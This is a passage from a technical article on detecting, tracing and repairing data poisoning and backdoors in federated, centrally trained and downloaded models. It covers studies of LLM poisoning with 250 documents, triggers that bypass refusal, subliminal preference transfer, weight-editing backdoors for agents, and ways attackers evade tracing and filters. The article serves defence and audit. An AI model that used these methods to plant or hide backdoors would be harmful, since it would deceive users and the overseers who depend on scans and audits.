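Anyone who breaks into the server after training could also use the stored updates to learn about patients, even if the operator no longer needs those updates.

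### The harm that comes first

Tracing can't protect the patients whose misread scans reveal the attack. If a backdoor affects one scan in 10,000 and the hospitals read 2,000 scans a week, it causes an error about every five weeks, or roughly ten a year. The investigation starts only if a doctor notices that these errors have something in common.

Untargeted attacks make the whole model worse, so an operator notices them quickly. But FLForensics can't trace the cause, because no particular input distinguishes the attackers' influence from everyone else's. Operators still need a robust rule against this kind of damage.

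Defenders can sometimes trace poisoning to its source during training, before harm is found. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), a server flagged all 72 malicious contributions and only one of 288 honest ones, but it could probe the signal features likely to carry a trigger. A hospital consortium may have no comparable list of features to probe.

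### Attackers who expect to be traced

An attacker who knows about FLForensics can attack less often. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when each malicious participant attacked at random in only some rounds:

| Chance of attacking in a round | Backdoor success | Malicious participants missed | Honest participants accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 61% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
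| 20% | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |

The researchers conclude that attackers can evade the trace only by weakening their attack. But in the last row, seven of 20 attackers escaped and the backdoor still worked one time in five, which may be enough for a fraudster who can keep trying. Attackers who learn which rounds the server saves could also behave well in those rounds, so the server should choose them at random and keep the choice secret until training ends.

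Rose and colleagues found a weakness in methods that unlearn one owner's data at a time. If two hospitals hold the same poisoned scans, removing either hospital's data leaves the other copy in place, so the error persists and both hospitals look innocent. The researchers also attacked such a method by adding random label errors to the poisoned data. With four malicious owners, the method identified none, while UTrace identified 95 percent.

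Shan and colleagues tested four countermeasures against their own method, and the most effective one reduced precision and recall by less than 4 percent. CodeTracer also remained effective when attackers padded their files with irrelevant code or wrote comments meant to mislead the language model.

False reports are harder to handle, because all these methods assume that the reported error is genuine. An attacker could try to incriminate an honest hospital by inventing a bad output or by searching for an image that the model gets wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports before tracing begins. Running the reported image through the released model would expose an invented output, but it would reproduce the error on an image the attacker had searched for.

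### Repairing the model

The operator can withdraw the model as soon as it confirms the backdoor, even before it identifies the culprit. It may also be able to return to an earlier copy, unless the attack began in round 1 and left no clean copy. If the culprit joined in round 400, the copy from round 399 is free of its influence, but the hospitals lose all later training by going back to it.

The most reliable repair is to retrain the model without the culprit. FLForensics tried this in the CIFAR-10 test where tracing had missed two of 20 attackers. The backdoor's success rate fell from 17.4 to 5.6 percent, and accuracy rose from 81.9 to 82.8 percent. Retraining also tests the accusation, since an error that persists suggests that the investigators blamed the wrong hospital or missed another attacker.

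Repeating 1,000 rounds takes a lot of work from every honest hospital. A method called FedRecover reduces that work by using the stored training history, which is another reason to keep updates.

Unlearning is faster but less certain. The version in Poison Forensics trains the model to give no particular answer on the suspect examples while still fitting the rest. Shan and colleagues designed it as a quick test of whether those examples were responsible for the harm, and it doesn't guarantee that every effect of the poison is gone. Some methods developed for privacy requests offer such guarantees, but they are slow and work poorly for removing many examples. After any repair, the operator should test the new model with the trigger, and separately on the patients whose data was removed.

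### From an account to a culprit

Tracing ends at a training example, a dataset or an account. Reaching somebody who deserves a penalty takes further steps, each with its own evidence:

| Step | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| From an update to an account | The account's signature | Someone stole the signing key |
| From an account to an organization | Identity checks at enrollment | Someone registered under a false name |
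| From several accounts to one actor | Shared devices, payment details or network addresses | Honest participants use the same supplier |
| From an organization to a person | Internal records of who changed the labels | An intruder used an employee's login |

Fake accounts matter most where enrollment is open. In *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who return with a stealthier attack after the server expels them. Twenty participants trained a model to predict diabetes. Using a cryptographic identity check to keep expelled attackers from reconnecting raised the model's final accuracy from 50.5 to 74 percent with Krum, and from 58.1 to 74.6 percent with the trimmed mean.

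The check proves that a participant holds the key for a given identity, but it can't stop an attacker from enrolling under a new identity. Szeląg and colleagues accept that their approach works only where identities are hard to change, so it suits hospitals better than phones. The earlier verdict must also be correct, because a false positive would permanently exclude an honest participant.

Similar influence scores don't prove that several accounts belong to one actor. Two hospitals that bought the same mislabeled scans from a vendor would push the model toward the same error and could appear to be colluding. Investigators should compare the hospitals' data sources before alleging collusion.

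A trace may also lead to an honest hospital that was hacked. FLForensics counts hijacked participants as malicious because their updates do the same damage as an attacker's. Shan and colleagues note that a trace may lead to either an unreliable data supplier or a breached server. The consortium has to stop using the poisoned contributions in both cases, but a hacked hospital needs new keys, restored records and a way to rejoin, while a hospital that cheated may face expulsion.

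## Training data held in one place and models from outside

Collecting training data in one place favors detection. A company that does so can open a suspicious item and read it, which a federated server can't do with a hospital's records. Removing one item from millions also loses little useful data, and hardly anyone would contest the removal of one web page. But the company may have far too many items to read, and an attacker may need to poison only a few of them.

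A company that downloads a finished model has no other contributions to compare it with, so it cannot look for outliers or take a median.

### Filtering by hidden features

Data filtering is detection applied to training examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that later researchers have used as a standard point of comparison. It relies on the fact that a network with a backdoor reacts strongly to the trigger. Images that carry the trigger therefore stand out in the network's internal features, even if they look ordinary to a person. The filter handles one label at a time:

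1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each example with that label, record its features, a list of numbers from one of the network's last layers.
3. Center the features by subtracting their average.
4. Find v, the direction in which the centered features vary most. Mathematicians call it the top singular vector.
5. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction: score = (centered features · v)².
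6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the operator expects.
7. After treating every label this way, train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose six scans labeled "healthy" each have two features. Their average is (1, 1), and the centered features vary most along the diagonal, so v is (0.71, 0.71).

| Scan | Features | Centered features | Score |
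|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| Poisoned | (6, 6) | (5, 5) | 50 |

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabeled images to a class of 5,000. One backdoor worked 99.8 percent of the time before filtering and 1 percent afterward, about the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case they report, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 74 to 2 percent.

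The filter removes many clean examples by design. If an operator expects up to 250 poisoned images in each of ten classes and only one class is poisoned, the filter removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. A genuine scan of a healthy child with features of (6, 6) would score as high as the poisoned one. To test a class with two kinds of clean examples, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and the filter still removed nearly all the poison. But each kind made up about half of the class, so the test doesn't cover a rare group.

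An auditor can repeat the scoring if the operator keeps the network, the features and the limit. The auditor can also look at the removed images. If every one has a small mark in the corner, that is far better evidence of poisoning than a high score.

### Poison that doesn't stand out

The filter works only if poisoned examples form a separate group. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks designed to avoid this separation. The attacker puts the trigger on some images but leaves their labels correct, so the network has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The attacker also uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and uses the full trigger only on the finished model.

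These are the results of spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled images in each attack:

| Attack | Poisoned images removed | Backdoor success before filtering | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 98% | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Patch that works on only one class of images | 63% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive attack with a faint overlay | 13% | 76.5% | 62.0% |
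| Adaptive attack with faint patches | 10% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

In the second row, the filter removed almost two thirds of the poison without weakening the backdoor, so a filter's detection rate is a poor guide to the safety of a model trained on the remaining data.

A stronger filter of the same kind, SPECTRE, removed at least 96 percent of the poison in six older attacks, but at most 7 percent in the two adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled images to 1,000, so using fewer helps an attacker avoid detection.

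The spectral signatures filter discarded 15 percent of the clean images when there was no poison, but accuracy fell only from 92.0 to 90.9 percent. An earlier paper, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), reports that the filter found none of 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

### A vote among models that saw different data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply tolerance to training data. Their method judges no example. It limits how many models each example can influence:

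1. A fixed formula assigns every training example to one of k parts. For images, the formula can add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
2. The company trains a separate model on each part.
3. For a new scan, all k models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing a training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 300 models vote "malignant" and 180 vote "benign". Each change can at worst move one vote from "malignant" to "benign", which narrows the gap by two. After 60 changes the vote is tied at 240 each. The general formula is

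certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. With 300 votes against 180, no attacker who adds or removes up to 60 examples can change the answer, or 59 if ties go to "benign".

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it may remove the old version from one part and add the new version to another. The same vote therefore guarantees protection against only 30 altered examples.

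The guarantee reduces accuracy, since each model learns from a small fraction of the data. In the table below, the certificate is the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer. The training times are totals on one graphics processor, though the models can train in parallel.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate | Training time |
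|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

The ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92 to 93 percent accuracy. A company that used 50 voting models instead would lose more than 20 percentage points to gain protection against nine images out of 50,000. Every diagnosis would also require running 50 models instead of one.

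The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images without their labels. They also ignore the labels when assigning images to parts, so a changed label affects only one vote. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89 percent accurate and the certificate rose to 392 labels. This version assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

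Later work has improved the guarantee without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in a fixed pattern that gives a stronger certificate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defense can achieve. If the conjecture is true and the models learn from few examples as efficiently as any method can, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

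### Why the certificate suits an auditor

An auditor can recompute the certificate from two vote counts and can check the votes by retraining a few of the models. Each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models takes about a minute and a half to retrain. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds so that retraining gives the same model.

The certificate comes with each diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the poison. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

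With a record of who supplied each scan, the company can also use the certificate to clear a supplier. If a vendor supplied 40 scans and the certificate for a disputed diagnosis is 60, the company would have reached the same diagnosis without the vendor's data, so the vendor can't have caused the error alone, even if it was dishonest. If the vendor supplied 1,000 scans, the certificate is too small to rule out the vendor as the sole cause.

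A certificate doesn't establish that the diagnosis is right. Voting can also suppress minorities, as a median does. If a collection contains 200 scans of children and the company splits it among 50 models, each model is trained on about four of those scans and probably learns little about children.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

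They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

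The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

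A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to measure during training, but it is also one of the simplest kinds. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior requires more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

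### When the number stays the same and the share shrinks

A near-constant number is bad news for defenses that look for a poisoned fraction. Tran and colleagues proved that their filter can separate poison from clean data if

(distance between the average clean and average poisoned features)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits how much the features vary in any direction. At a share of 5 percent, the averages must be 11σ apart. At 0.00016 percent, the formula requires more than 1,900σ. The filter may work with less, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but its proof offers no comfort at that scale.

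In a large training set, even a low false positive rate flags many clean documents. If all documents in the largest training set were as long as the poisoned ones, it would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that flagged 0.1 percent of them would flag 155,000. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, more than 99.8 percent of those flagged would be clean. The company could still delete every flagged document and lose only about 0.1 percent of its training data.

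A bound on average error doesn't help much either, since a backdoor with a rare trigger can stay within even a tiny bound.

Partitioning certifies against a number of poisoned examples rather than a share of the training data, so the defender benefits if an attack needs the same number of documents at every model size. With k models, the certificate covers at most k/2 examples, so protection against 250 added documents takes at least 500 models. Dividing the 600-million-parameter model's training text among 500 models would give each 24 million tokens, while dividing the 13-billion-parameter model's text would give each 520 million.

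At 20 tokens per parameter, even 520 million tokens is enough for only a 26-million-parameter model, so the company would be replacing one model of 13 billion parameters with 500 far weaker ones. It would also have to combine the models' outputs by vote, which is simple for a diagnosis but awkward for an essay.

A company could use fewer parts and give up the certificate. If it split the data at random among five models, 250 poisoned documents would leave about 50 in each, below the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in the experiments. An attacker could respond by planting five times as many. This estimate extrapolates from one simple backdoor, but it suggests that partitioning could make poisoning harder with far fewer parts than a useful guarantee requires.

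### When no single document is poisoned

Fine-tuning data often come from a supplier, and sometimes from another model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* how a supplier can plant a preference without writing anything suspicious. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that referred to the target, however indirectly. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. One answer, for example, explained an API as "A software intermediary". Other models trained on the data still came to favor the target.

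The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4.1 Mini answered with the target after training on filtered data. The questions included requests to name a favorite. Models trained on clean data almost never answered with the target.

| Defense | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
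| A language model told how the attack works | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| A classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| Rewriting every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |

Spectral signatures did no better than removing examples at random. Rewriting helped more for Reagan and Stalin than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call its effect marginal, but it didn't help at all for the United Kingdom.

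In these tests, every example came from the poisoned source, so a filter had no clean majority to compare the examples with. Partitioning would also fail, because all the models would train on poisoned data.

Unlike the attack Souly and colleagues studied, this one depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. A company could therefore weaken the attack by limiting how much of the data comes from any one supplier. That limit would not protect against the attack Souly and colleagues studied, in which 250 documents are enough to plant a trigger.

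No example in the dataset is false or harmful, so an investigator cannot prove the attack by pointing to a single document. The evidence has to concern the supplier and the dataset as a whole. Questioning the trained model directly can help. A judge model found something odd in every such test of a model with a constant preference, but also in 30 percent of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

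### Scanning a downloaded model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to examine the model. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research toward a scanner for models whose weights are public. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorize parts of their training data, including poison. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, the procedure has three steps:

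1. Get the model to reproduce text it has memorized.
2. Pick out pieces of that text that could be triggers.
3. Score each piece by whether it causes the unusual outputs and internal attention patterns typical of a backdoor, and rank the candidates.

The company doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim, and the scan involves no training. But the company needs access to the model itself, so it can't scan a proprietary model it reaches only through the provider's service.

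*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies.

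The scanner is likely to do worse when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

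A scan that returns a trigger can give an auditor unusually good evidence, because anyone with the model can enter the trigger and watch the behavior change. This is much harder to dispute than a cosine similarity or an outlier score, though it doesn't identify who planted the backdoor. A negative scan is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor without any training, by changing a model's weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes one such method, Lazarus, which makes an agent run an attacker's command when it encounters a trigger. A filter on training data would miss this attack because it involves no poisoned documents. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons is enough to plant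 the backdoor, but the most capable AI agents can find such edits because the changed weights look anomalous.

Finding part of a backdoor's mechanism isn't always enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. An operator who disables the features that react to a trigger should therefore test whether the backdoor still works.

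### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company that trains a model for others can hide a backdoor from any practical test.

Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. The dishonest company adds a check to the model for a valid signature in tiny details of the input. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input that makes it misbehave.

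A buyer who reads the model's code could notice the signature check, so for some simple kinds of network the researchers hid the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. Even with the complete network and its training data, a buyer then can't feasibly tell whether it contains a backdoor. The proof doesn't cover large language models, and it concerns an attacker who controls the training, which takes much more power than planting documents on the web.

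Tolerance can still work where detection can't. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. Suppose the right answer is always twice the input, and a model gets this right except at 7, where a backdoor makes it return 100. The buyer never asks about 7. Instead, the buyer picks a random number r, asks about 7 + r and about r, and subtracts:

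answer for 7 = model(7 + r) − model(r)

If r is 5, this gives 24 − 10 = 14. If r is 20, it gives 54 − 40 = 14. The attacker can't prepare for the questions because they are random. A model that answered many of them wrongly would also be wrong on many ordinary inputs, and an accuracy test would reveal that. The buyer can repeat the procedure with several random numbers and take the median, in case one of them produces a wrong answer.

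Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks in which the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other regular patterns. The method depends on this structure. Tumor diagnosis lacks it, so a hospital can't use the method on its scans.

The available methods for removing backdoors from language models are not guaranteed to work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of training that disturbs a model's internal state. In the tested models, this made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the triggers. An operator can use such training without accusing anyone and can document exactly what was done. But an operator who removes a backdoor without finding it has nothing to report to the publisher and no reason to warn others who downloaded the same model.

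### Records of origin

Provenance records describe where data or a model came from and what happened to them on the way. They contain no verdict, so they have no threshold and produce no false positives. For a document, a useful entry would hold:

- the supplier or web address, and the date of collection
- a fingerprint of the exact text
- every cleaning step that changed it
- the training runs that used it

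At 200 bytes per entry, records for 155 million documents would take up about 31 gigabytes, far less than an archive of federated updates.

These records are useful once something else raises a suspicion. If a scanner recovers a trigger phrase, the company can search its data for it, then look up where the matching documents came from and which of its other models used them. If 250 documents came from three websites registered in the same week, that is evidence of coordination, which scoring each document separately could not provide. If the harm has no searchable phrase, the company first needs to find the documents with a tracing method such as unlearning.

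The record of training data has to identify the version of each article used, even when the source is reputable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27 percent of one widely used training collection. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. An entry that reads only "Wikipedia" wouldn't distinguish the poisoned text from the clean text.

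For a downloaded model, the equivalent is a fingerprint of the weights, signed by the publisher. If somebody changes even ten neurons after the signing, the fingerprint no longer matches. The check does not detect a backdoor that the publisher or an intruder planted before the signing, but the signature still proves which organization released the model, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

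Provenance has to cover both datasets and saved models, because an attack on either can do more than spoil predictions. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can let an attacker run code on the victim's computers. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model. That combination is probably the only way to build a case against a supplier like the one in their experiments, since the records connect the supplier to the dataset and a test of the model connects the dataset to the harm.
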